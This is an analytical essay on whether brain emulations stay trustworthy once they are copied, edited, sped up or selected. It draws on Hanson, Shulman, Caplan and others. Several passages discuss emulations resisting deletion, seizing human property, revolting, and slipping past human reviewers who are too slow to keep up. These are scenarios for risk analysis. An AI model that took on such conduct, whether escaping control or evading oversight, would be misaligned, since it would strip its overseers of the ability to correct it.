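# Whether a brain emulation can still be trusted after it is sped up, edited, selected or given new powers

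## What an exact copy inherits from a trusted person

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Engineers would scan the brain of one person, called the original, in fine detail, turn the scan into a model, and run the model as software. If this worked well, the emulation would have the original's memories and opinions, think and act as the original would, and keep about the same promises. Many neuroscientists value the idea as a way to understand the brain. People who study the economics and risks of advanced technology are interested because software can run at a hundred times human speed or exist in ten thousand copies, and an employer or a government might one day give such copies important work.

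Suppose colleagues have relied on a person for decades. An exact copy of her, meaning an emulation that matches her mechanism at the moment of scanning and that nobody has altered since, seems to deserve the confidence she earned, even before anyone has tested it. This confidence is inherited trust, which rests on the original's conduct and on the mechanism she shares with the copy. It is mostly sound for an exact copy in familiar surroundings. But many proposed uses of emulations involve altered copies or very unfamiliar surroundings, so it matters what the trust depends on.

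### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts. Researchers first record activity in the living brain to learn how its neurons (nerve cells) behave. They then map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians chemically preserve the tissue, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which, and at which synapses (the contact points between them). Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, choose values for the unknown quantities that fit the recorded activity, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensory input and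 carries out movements.

The model runs in small time steps. At each step, the computer calculates the model's new state from the old one, as Linssen and Koene (2025) explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Between steps, the emulation is a very long list of numbers, which an operator can store as a saved state and later use to start any number of identical copies. Its speed is also adjustable. The speed factor is subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) divided by calendar time. If the hardware simulates one second of the emulation's life in a millisecond, the speed factor is 1,000 and the emulation experiences 1,000 days per calendar day.

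An emulation matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation may match them by any means. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from a 2008 roadmap for the field by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and views convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for trust because the diary model's good conduct is evidence about little beyond situations like those in the diary. An emulation should act as the original would even in situations where nobody ever observed her, because the same causes are at work.

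Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one that researchers have imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the whole brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Work on flies is much further along. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a connectome of more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, published in September 2026. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the control of a model fly brain, but the company had not released the part that joins brain to body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper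 Троицкий вариант — Наука, adds that the brain model behind such work takes only the wiring and the contact counts from the map. Its makers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because they could not measure each one. Larger models exist, but none copies an individual in any detail. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, built from general databases. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which describes the Fudan run, puts a working human emulation a few decades away.

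### Why emulations looked safer than designed AI

The best-known optimistic argument comes from people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. Anna Salamon presented it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that reported joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon argued that a designed AGI could have almost any goals. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and the range of possible values is much wider still. Most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us, so very few of the goals a designer could give a powerful system would lead it to leave human arrangements standing. Someone who copies a specific person does not have to specify suitable values from scratch, because the copy inherits that person's values. Emulations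 are in that sense "a relatively known quantity". Salamon added that because emulations would resemble people, institutions could also prepare much of what is needed for safety in advance.

She hedged all of this. She said emulations would "maybe" care about human interests, and she showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that human values have their own downsides. She concluded that a world with emulations is "probably better" placed to build safe AI, and said she was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive first.

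This argument relies on what people know about humans in general, which is only modestly reassuring. People know fairly well what humans do with an advantage over others, and some of it is dreadful. The argument is much stronger when it concerns one person whose conduct others have watched for years, and an operator would use that version.

The case for emulations relies on our familiarity with the person copied, but much of the benefit comes from running the copy in ways no person has lived. Salamon pointed out that a project with a four-year lead over its rivals would have 4,000 subjective years for careful safety work if its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed. No human has lived at that speed or for that long. Salamon saw a similar problem with editing. She allowed that emulations could enhance their own cognition, but said that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman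 fast".

### The argument in five premises

From here on, "the record" means the original person's observed conduct and the conditions under which people observed it. The reasoning behind inherited trust is as follows.

1. The original behaved well throughout her record, under certain conditions.
2. At the moment of scanning, the copy has the same mechanism as the original, in every respect that affects conduct.
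3. The copy's mechanism stays the same afterwards.
4. The copy will meet conditions similar to those in the record.
5. Nobody picked this copy in a way that makes the record misleading.

So the copy will probably behave as well as the original did.

People reason the same way about any colleague, except for the second premise. They expect someone who has behaved well so far to keep behaving well, provided she has not had a serious head injury or been offered a fortune, and provided they have heard about her failures as well as her successes. With an emulation, the match between scan and brain replaces the ordinary fact that she is still the same woman with the same brain.

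The five premises don't require the copy to be the same person as the original. In *Everything and More* (*Journal of Philosophy*), Mandelbaum separates the question of whether a copied brain would reproduce features such as personality, character and intelligence from the question of whether it would preserve the person's identity. Only the first question bears on trust. Someone who believes that the researcher died during the scan, and that the copy is a different person with her character, can still rely on the copy.

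Each way of altering a copy or its situation undermines a particular premise. An edit is a deliberate change to the software or its state, such as a simulated drug or a set of altered connections. It undermines premise 3 because the mechanism now running is no longer the one that produced the record. The passage of subjective time also undermines premise 3, but more gradually, because a mind changes as it learns. Speed and new powers can leave the mechanism unchanged, but they break premise 4 by putting the copy in conditions the original never faced, such as being among people who seem almost motionless to her or having nobody able to stop her. Speed also undermines premise 3, because more subjective time passes in each calendar day. Selection undermines premise 5. If an operator makes many variants (versions of the emulation that differ in state, training or edits) and keeps the one that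 scores best on some measure, the survivor may be unusual in exactly the respects that the original's record cannot reveal.

Two of the premises are weaker than they look, even for an unmodified copy. Taken literally, premise 3 is false of any working emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count the growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for a brain emulation, and a copy without them could hardly learn as a person does. An exact copy therefore starts to differ from the scan as soon as it runs. The premise must mean that the mechanism does not change in ways that affect conduct. The original person's record gives some support for that weaker claim, because the person was also learning throughout it and kept behaving well.

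Premise 4 is somewhat doubtful from the moment the copy wakes. She wakes without her old body and learns that her original is dead, because mapping destroys the brain. Her marriage, salary and legal standing may all be uncertain. People behave well partly because they have things to lose, and it is not obvious how much the copy still has to lose. An operator could restore some of her old life by giving her a familiar simulated office and honest answers about her position, but even the most faithful copy starts out in a situation her original never faced.

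### What 300 clean occasions are worth

An example with an invented researcher and invented numbers illustrates the first premise. Over 20 years, she had 300 chances, about 15 a year, to gain by breaching trust, such as by selling confidential results or reporting a failed safety check as passed, and she took none of them.

Assume that she had the same probability *p* of committing a breach on every occasion, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of 300 clean occasions in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* were 5%, that chance would be about two in ten million, so we could dismiss the possibility. If *p* were 1%, the chance would be 4.9%. If *p* were 0.1%, it would be 74%, so her record is quite consistent with a small but real tendency to cheat.

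After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Statisticians usually set this bound at the failure rate *p* that would have given the observed record only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives −*np* ≈ −3.0 for small *p*, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 occasions without a failure, the bound is about 1% per occasion.

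One per cent is an upper bound, and her true rate may be far lower. But that bound is less reassuring than a spotless 20-year career suggests. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of at least one breach in the next 100 occasions would be 63%. If her colleagues would have noticed only half of any breaches she committed, the bound doubles to 2%. Her occasions were also surely not independent, since they all involved the same woman, mostly in one kind of job, with many of the same people watching. If her colleagues are confident that her rate is much lower than 1%, and they may well be right, their confidence rests on more than the count. They have heard her reasons, and they know roughly how people with such reasons behave. An exact copy inherits that support too, as long as the reasons survive the scan and the copy still acts on them.

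Copying does not by itself fix the shortage of evidence. Suppose an operator starts 1,000 copies of the researcher from one saved state and offers each the same bribe, and all 1,000 refuse. If the copies receive the same inputs and contain no source of randomness, they must all give the same answer, so the 1,000 refusals count as only one trial. The exact upper bound on the probability that she accepts a bribe is then 95% (from 1 − *p* = 0.05), not the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for *n* = 1,000. The test therefore establishes almost nothing about how she responds to bribes in general.

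Varying the circumstances from copy to copy helps, but only to a limited extent. A standard approximation from survey statistics puts the effective number of independent trials for *n* copies at *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between one copy's result and another's. If *ρ* is 0.1, again for illustration, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. A million copies are also equivalent to about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Simply testing more copies therefore adds little, though there are cleverer ways to use copies as test subjects.

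The same dependence means that copies tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 different people each have an independent 1% chance of accepting a certain bribe. About ten of them accept, and the other 990 are there to notice. If the 1,000 are instead copies of one person who all respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none accepts and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of breaches is ten in both cases, but an organisation can survive ten corrupt employees much more easily than a thousand with nobody left to report them.

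### Whether the mechanism will be the same

The calculations above assume that the scan captured whatever made the researcher trustworthy. Linssen and Koene give reasons for caution. They treat fidelity, or how closely the emulation matches the original, as a matter of degree. Modellers choose how many compartments to divide each neuron into, how long each time step should be and how many bits to use for each number, and every improvement takes more computing power. Effects that are subtle individually may be large in combination. The map of the brain's connections may also contain mistakes. When researchers checked the connectome of a fruit-fly larva by hand, they found signs that the reconstruction had missed some connections. Many neuroscientists think that the pattern of connections stores memories, so similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort memories.

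If the copy could no longer do statistics, her supervisors would find out within a week. A small loss of scruple is much harder to see, because it shows only when she has something to gain by a breach of trust, which for the invented researcher happens about 15 times a year. Suppose a flaw in the scan had raised her chance of a breach from practically zero to 1% per occasion. It would take about 300 occasions, or 20 years at 15 a year, to reach a 95% chance of even one breach for anyone to catch. Competence at work is therefore poor evidence that premise 2 holds for her scruples.

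Mandelbaum questions whether a wiring diagram could reproduce a person's psychology at all. He finds it plausible that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, so that software with the right organisation would have beliefs. He thinks it much less clear that the same holds for conscious experience and motivational states. If neurochemical details below the level of the wiring matter, he argues, it is much harder to see how to build an emulation. An operator who wants reliable conduct does not need to settle whether the copy feels anything, provided the copy acts as the original would. But motivation matters, because trust in a person is largely trust in what moves her. An emulation built from wiring alone might know everything the researcher knew and want somewhat different things. A more detailed scan could in principle close the gap, though nobody can yet estimate what that would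 take.

The argument for inherited trust may also not apply to the earliest emulations. Shulman, who had worked with Salamon on the case for emulations as a known quantity, warned in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) that the first emulations good enough to do useful work might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whom developers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, until they performed well. Such a system would be derived from someone's brain, but it would not be a copy of that person in the sense the argument requires. The person's record would be no guide to the altered system, so premises 2 and 3 would both fail.

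Current practice makes the warning plausible. Modellers already fill in what they cannot measure with guesses and uniform values, and Linssen and Koene expect that modellers may have to tune a digital brain's parameters before it can perform computational tasks. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a whole mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have a great deal to tune. A developer who tunes a model until it does its job can measure whether it works but has no comparable measure of whether it is still honest. Developers could wait until they had faithful copies of stable, loyal people, but Shulman thought that a business or state that did so would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, and that the longer the necessary wait, the more likely somebody would be to deploy untrustworthy emulations first.

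## Why operators would alter a trusted copy

Shulman worried that a careful developer of the first emulations could lose to a careless one. The problem remains once faithful copies exist, because an operator can still try to get more work out of a copy by changing her. The temptation to do so depends on what emulations cost, what they earn and who else is running them.

### Hanson's emulation economy

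Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, examines these questions in *The Age of Em* (2016), starting with the cost of an extra worker. "Em" is his word for an emulation. A hospital that wants a second human surgeon has to find someone who has spent years training, but it can copy an emulated surgeon for the cost of another computer. As long as surgeons earn more than computers cost to rent, someone can profit by making another copy, and each copy lowers the wage a little. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful "tweaks" to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If the computer costs, say, $5 an hour, the surgeon would earn at most about $20.

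An employer who can hire a million copies of the best worker has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original. Employers would therefore choose originals mainly for their output. This could help trust in some ways, because Hanson thinks the most productive emulations would tend to be conscientious and agreeable. He also expects most emulations to be older, and older ones to lie less.

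Today's factories can make machines quickly, but they can't make workers. Emulations run on hardware that factories can make, so the labour force could grow as fast as the stock of machines. Hanson estimates that existing factories take one to three months to produce the equivalent of their own machines, and he expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks. He gets a similar figure from past jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The whole emulation era might last a year or two. If the number of emulations doubled monthly, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month safety review.

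Hanson openly assumes that emulations are cheap, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. He also assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks". In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate of his own reliability. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they fail.

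The assumption about tweaks is less protective than it sounds, because it rules out redesigned minds but allows simulated drugs. The wage estimate also already supposes 1,000 useful tweaks, so an unaltered copy in Hanson's economy would compete with altered ones from early on.

That economy is not close, and it may never arrive. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to about five times human speed. Its thinking would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human's, so copying would not pull down wages. The memo also forecasts that human-level AI will arrive well before emulations, contrary to Hanson's assumption, and that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI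 for cognitive work. Hanson argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that his scenario stays relevant even if emulations collect only 10% of world income at first. That may be right for the jobs they keep. But if AI did the same work for less than an emulation's hardware costs, no employer would copy emulations for their labour.

### Why groups that accept deletion might win

Hanson describes emulations that mostly earn their own living. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that workers who look after themselves would lose out to superorganisms. He used that term for groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

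Much of the advantage comes from members letting the operator delete them. People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An operator can save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short job comes in. When the job is done, the operator deletes the copy and gives the computer to a fresh one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of less than an hour. Hanson, who also expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, puts the saving at a factor of two or three. But an emulation who cares about her own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

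An operator can start a copy from a state saved on a good morning and delete it at lunchtime without changing how it works. But if the copy objects to being deleted, the operator has a reason to alter her. Some people might not object. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if another copy would carry on with her life. Shulman expected operators to start with people like these and then use psychological methods to strengthen their acceptance of deletion.

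The other large advantage builds up through repeated selection. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also test changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences in the same way. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. A group whose members accept deletion can run such experiments cheaply. It can also keep the profits, because its members will not make unlicensed copies of an improved version of themselves.

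Shulman thinks that when everybody is near subsistence, risky alterations could spread among operators who would each have preferred to avoid them. Suppose, for illustration, that a faithful copy earns $102 a day and renting her computer costs $100. A rival alters its copies so that they do 10% more work and each earn about $112. The rival can now outbid the faithful copy for computers, and once the rent passes $102, she loses money every day. Even if the alteration carries a small risk of insanity or changed values, the rival may still use it, and so may everyone else who wants to stay in business.

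The result depends heavily on the margin. A copy who earned $400 on $100 of computing, at the top of Hanson's range, could survive competition from a rival who was 10% better until rents had almost quadrupled. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger once a market has reached subsistence than before.

### Hanson's objections to superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values require sacrifices. Species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups such as teams, but much less in large ones such as nations. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. An operator who keeps going back to a single version loses those adaptations, and the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks evolution has already fitted people for loyal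 teams, so pushing loyalty further might reduce mental agility.

He added that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains. Before a copy exists, she can agree to start with certain resources and to end when she can no longer pay for her computer. Farmers have long lived under similar terms, because those who could not get enough food from their land faced starvation.

This is a good objection to a worldwide superorganism, but it does much less to reassure someone relying on one altered copy. Hanson concedes that many workers would be copies of one intensely trained emulation, which would make it easier for them to coordinate on values. He also concedes some selection for those who accept the terms peacefully, though less than a superorganism would need. A copy who agreed on Monday to end on Friday may feel differently on Friday, and her employer then has to rely on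 force or on having made her someone who keeps such bargains. Landlords couldn't edit their tenants, so the comparison with farmers doesn't settle which of these is cheaper for the employer.

### Whether employers would want docile workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib, an economics website, in June 2016. Two of them bear on alteration. Caplan asks why employers who can copy anybody wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they wouldn't motivate them with pain. Employers today can't use pain because workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists worked fast under a regime they couldn't leave.

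Caplan added in a July post for Econlib that employers would know exactly how much to demand. They could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see how much those copies achieved, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing less.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. He argued that emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by pain, and that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he reported that he had searched productivity research and found nothing to suggest that robot-like or tortured workers do best in modern jobs. Caplan answered on Econlib that this research concerns people who are free to quit.

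Neither Caplan nor Hanson has the evidence he needs, since Caplan has one striking example and Hanson has a large literature about workers in a different position. But an operator could run his own test by starting 50 copies from the same saved state under each regime and comparing their output within days. He would learn little about their loyalty, though, because a resentful copy may work just as hard until she has a chance to act on her resentment. A terrorised copy can also have exactly the brain that the original had, but her situation has changed. Her good conduct among colleagues who respected her is weak evidence of how she will treat people who torture her.

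The dispute also matters for the rest of the book. On Econlib, Caplan judged five of its pages, chosen at random, and called Hanson about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% wrong from the same remarks and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like.

Caplan also gives a reason to make emulations docile. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance of a seizure within one human year at around 40%, because emulations live through millennia in that time. That estimate requires about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical speed factor of 1,000, a human year would contain 40 generations of 25 years each, and the chance would be about 18%. That would still frighten most owners, who could respond by slowing the emulations down or making them more submissive. Caplan expects heavy selection for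 docility and finds it reassuring.

Caplan's objection to the growth estimate would suggest less pressure to alter copies. He argues that zoning, regulation, natural resources and location would all slow growth, and he puts the odds of the economy doubling every month at one in a million, even if emulations exist. Hanson replies that similar obstacles gave way before farming and industry took off. Caplan seems right that rapid growth would have to clear bottlenecks faster and faster, though one in a million is a very confident estimate for an economy nobody has seen. Operators would still be under pressure to alter copies if growth were slow, because the loss-making copy in the example above fails whether or not the economy is growing.

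### Drugged workers

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics but thinks Hanson doesn't follow it to its conclusion. Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality to save time. Alexander adds that operators could give them a simulated stimulant that acts only on the parts of the brain where it helps, since there is no body to suffer side effects and the operator can reload a saved copy if the mind goes wrong. He also imagines employers controlling their workers' reward centres, the parts of the brain that make things feel worth doing. He doubts that emulations will come before AI, but if they do, he expects them to be "lobotomized and drugged" until they are effectively inhuman.

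In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the ordinary human mind is well suited to work. He says that breaks make people more productive, and that mind-wandering distracts from the current task but uncovers hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their task, he adds, often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive early in the era of emulations, but gives no assurance about later.

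This argument is fair for managers and scientists, but it works less well for the jobs that Hanson himself expects to be most common. A copy who lives for one hour, does one task and disappears needs no break, and any hidden opportunity she notices may disappear with her. A stimulant could easily be profitable for such work. Hanson's argument is more likely to apply to a trusted researcher, so the commercial case for drugging her is weaker, at least while her employer wants her judgement as well as her time.

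### A faithful firm and its rival

A 2025 debate on whether uploading people could produce AI that shares their values raised the question of which of two rival firms would win. One uses only faithful copies. The other builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, where a person holds about seven, and doesn't care how human they remain.

Altered copies might take a while to outnumber faithful ones through ordinary growth. Suppose they start as 1% of the workforce and grow 10% faster, doubling 11 times while the faithful copies double 10 times. They become the majority after the faithful copies have doubled about 66 times. That takes five and a half years at one doubling a month, which is longer than Hanson's whole era, and roughly a thousand years at today's pace of about one doubling every 15 years. With a 1% advantage, even monthly doubling would take about 55 years. These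 figures support those who thought the faithful firm could win, who suggested giving it a modest head start and reducing the cost of staying faithful almost to zero.

But the rival doesn't have to grow that way, because an edit is software and its owner can license it. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an edit that cut processing by 10% could take over an industry if its owner licensed it for a small share of wages. It would spread about as fast as firms chose to install it. The million-item mind goes well beyond Hanson's limited tweaks, and if anyone could build one, 10% would be far too low a guess for its advantage.

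The faithful firm could try to charge more for reliability. If an altered worker were one percentage point more likely to commit a breach on each of 15 occasions a year, and each breach cost the client $10 million, a faithful worker would save the client an average of $1.5 million a year. The client might pay that much extra if it could tell the two kinds of worker apart. But such a small difference could stay hidden for 20 years, so the rival can advertise faithful copies too, and the faithful firm can charge a premium only if someone can inspect what each firm is actually running.

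### Brakes on the competition

Regulators could ban risky edits, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would have to know which emulations were running and whether anyone had changed them. This might be fairly easy at first because, on the 2026 memo's figures, one emulation fills a large data centre, which is hard to hide. But the wiring data for a brain come to only about two petabytes, which would fit on a hundred 20-terabyte disks, so once hardware becomes cheap, a smuggled copy could run almost anywhere. Hanson says that only strong global coordination could regulate copying, and that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

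Competition between countries adds to the pressure to alter copies. Shulman argued that a country without restrictions could gain most of the world's economic and military power, so other countries would abandon their own restrictions. Such a country might also be readier for war. If a strike killed 90% of its inhabitants, a superorganism could replace them from saved states as it rebuilt its hardware, whereas people who value their own lives would see the loss as a catastrophe. A country that banned emulations altogether could hardly keep up with a neighbour whose economy doubled every month and so grew 4,096 times larger in a year. A ban on edits alone would be much easier to sustain. If edits sped up growth by 10%, the abstaining country's economy would still be a bit less than half the size of its rival's after a year.

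A monopoly on the technology would remove the rival, and the high early costs make a monopoly more likely. By the memo's estimate, scanning a single human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers, so few organisations could do it and none could easily do it in secret. To keep its monopoly, the owner would have to prevent theft of both the software and the scans, and stay ahead of everyone else. It could then leave copies unaltered without losing to a rival, but it would have to restrain itself, because nobody else would stop it from altering them.

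Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively take the opposite side, favouring open research and open-source software. Their argument depends on computer security. If owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe and openness makes it safer, but openness may be more dangerous if computing time is easy to steal and computers are deeply insecure. Security would also matter for alteration, since a thief who takes a saved state can edit it. Open software would help outsiders check what an operator had done.

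Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Less confidently, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there are more emulations at the start. If scanning came first, there would probably be a period when operators could copy people but could make few useful edits.

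Shulman suggests a single global authority, or "singleton", as a brake. States that distrust each other could each contribute copies of people they trust to joint inspection teams. Open-source software would protect the inspectors from tampering, and their messages to and from the outside would be short and public. Their governments would regularly restore them to saved states to prevent drift and keep them from carrying secrets home. Shulman thinks there could be enough of these copies to assign one to each of the other residents. They could enforce either a liberal constitution or what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

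All of these restraints concentrate power, and the global authority concentrates it most. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations anyway, partly because leaders can run faster than the people they rule. Emulations would also struggle to resist, because whoever controls their hardware can pause them. Power may change character, so Shulman's scheme can limit dangerous alterations only if its inspectors, themselves copies of trusted people, still behave well when given authority that no original has held.

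### A project with no labour market

A small, closed project that runs a few emulations for research is under much less pressure to alter them, because nobody undercuts its copies' wages and it doesn't have to make a profit every day. Its director would still be tempted to edit them. At the memo's prices, a year of one copy's work (2,000 hours) would cost $40 million to $160 million, so an edit that got the same work done in 10% less time would save $4 million to $16 million a year per copy. But the director could turn down that saving without immediately losing the project.

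Deadlines are harder to resist. Suppose the project has the four-year lead that Salamon imagined, and could finish its safety work in two years by using copies that each run for an hour at their peak and are then deleted. If its emulations refuse to be deleted, and Hanson's factor of two is right, the work takes four years and just fits. If the factor is three, the work takes six years, and the director must persuade the emulations to agree to deletion, edit them until they do, or accept that a less careful rival will finish first. The project would be under the kind of pressure that Shulman described even if it had never sold its emulations' labour.

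Fear could have the same effect. A director who is nervous about fast, capable copies may want to make them more loyal even if nobody else is working on emulations. In a closed project, the people who make that edit may be the only ones who check it.

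## Running a copy faster than a human brain

An operator can speed up a copy without editing her. She keeps the same memories and connections, and the computer runs through them faster. Speed alone doesn't change her, but in practice it has two important side effects. Everyone outside seems very slow to her, and she can live through decades before any of them has had time to react.

### Clock speed alone

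An emulation program applies the same rule at every time step, *s*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₙ, *x*ₙ), where *s*ₙ is the model's state at step *n* and *x*ₙ is the input from the senses. The rule does not depend on calendar time. Suppose an operator starts two copies from the same saved state, gives them the same inputs at the same steps (and the same random numbers, if the model uses any), and runs one at human speed and the other 1,000 times faster. Both go through the same states in the same order. If the slow copy would refuse a bribe at step ten billion, the fast copy refuses it at the same step, which it reaches sooner.

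Neither copy can tell whether she is the fast one or the slow one, because the clock on the wall and the colleague across the desk in the fast copy's simulated office have sped up along with her. In her post *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), Katja Grace explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since the memory only has to hold the contents of its brain.

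An operator can check that only the clock speed has changed by replaying a recorded day at both speeds and comparing the final states. They should match to the last digit, as long as the computers do their arithmetic in the same order. If they don't match, something else has changed. This can happen because an operator can also speed up a model by reducing the computation it needs, for example by taking longer time steps or using fewer bits for each number. Those shortcuts lower the model's fidelity, so a copy sped up that way has also been edited.

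### Waiting for slow people

The argument above requires every input to speed up equally. A simulated office can speed up with the copy, but a human supervisor can't. At a speed factor of 1,000, a supervisor who thinks for five seconds before answering keeps the copy waiting for 83 subjective minutes. For the copy, a one-hour human review lasts about 42 days, the staff's eight hours of sleep last 11 months, and a weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about seven years.

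Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) expected the world to seem sluggish to fast emulations. Computers would seem slower and so be less useful to them, and communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. In his later book on the same subject, Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At the speed of light, a signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This feels like a tenth of a second to them, and a longer delay would start to exceed their reaction times. A signal from London to New York and back takes at least 37 milliseconds, which would feel like 37 seconds.

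These delays make good conduct harder even if the copy's character hasn't changed. In her old job, the researcher sent doubtful results to a reviewer and waited an hour. If she follows the same rule now, she waits six weeks each time. The fact that she never broke the rule when it meant waiting an hour is weak evidence that she will keep it when it means waiting six weeks, especially if the reviewer nearly always says yes. Premise 4 requires conditions like those in her record, so it fails even though nobody has edited her mind.

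The operator could pause her until each reply arrives, so that she experiences no wait. But pausing gives up most of the speed. Suppose she needs a one-hour review after every subjective day of work. The day takes 86 seconds of calendar time and the review takes 3,600, so she runs for about 2% of the time and her effective speed factor is 23. To get close to 1,000, the operator has to let her work for long stretches without consulting anyone who thinks at normal human speed.

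### Company at the same speed

An emulation running much faster than the people around it will need company. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though he expected even crude eyes and fingers to help a lot. For emulations running about 260 times faster than humans, he imagined miniature trees and houses under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that somebody could drive an emulation insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else, but argues that any competent scheme would avoid this.

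That seems right about solitary confinement, because an operator can run other emulations at the same speed. But her companions would all be fast emulations, perhaps including many copies of herself. A two-hour dinner with a human friend would last 83 days for her. She could hardly keep up a marriage or a friendship with anyone who knew her original, and these are the people whose good opinion she used to care about.

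Her separation from humans also weakens one of Hanson's reassurances. He compared the fear of an emulation revolt to the fear that short people might rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. Short people don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting emulations live and work among ordinary humans as fully as possible. This is good advice at human speed, but it is close to impossible to follow at a speed factor of 1,000, which he later took to be typical.

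In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, Bollich, Hill and colleagues asked college students to make the same moral decisions in their first and final years. Students mostly kept their positions relative to one another, but as a group they became more likely to help a friend at the expense of society's rules. They were young adults in an unusual period of life, so the result is weak evidence about how a 50-year-old researcher would change. Still, a fast copy's loyalties might shift in a similar way, because her friends would be other fast copies and society's rules would come from people she almost never meets.

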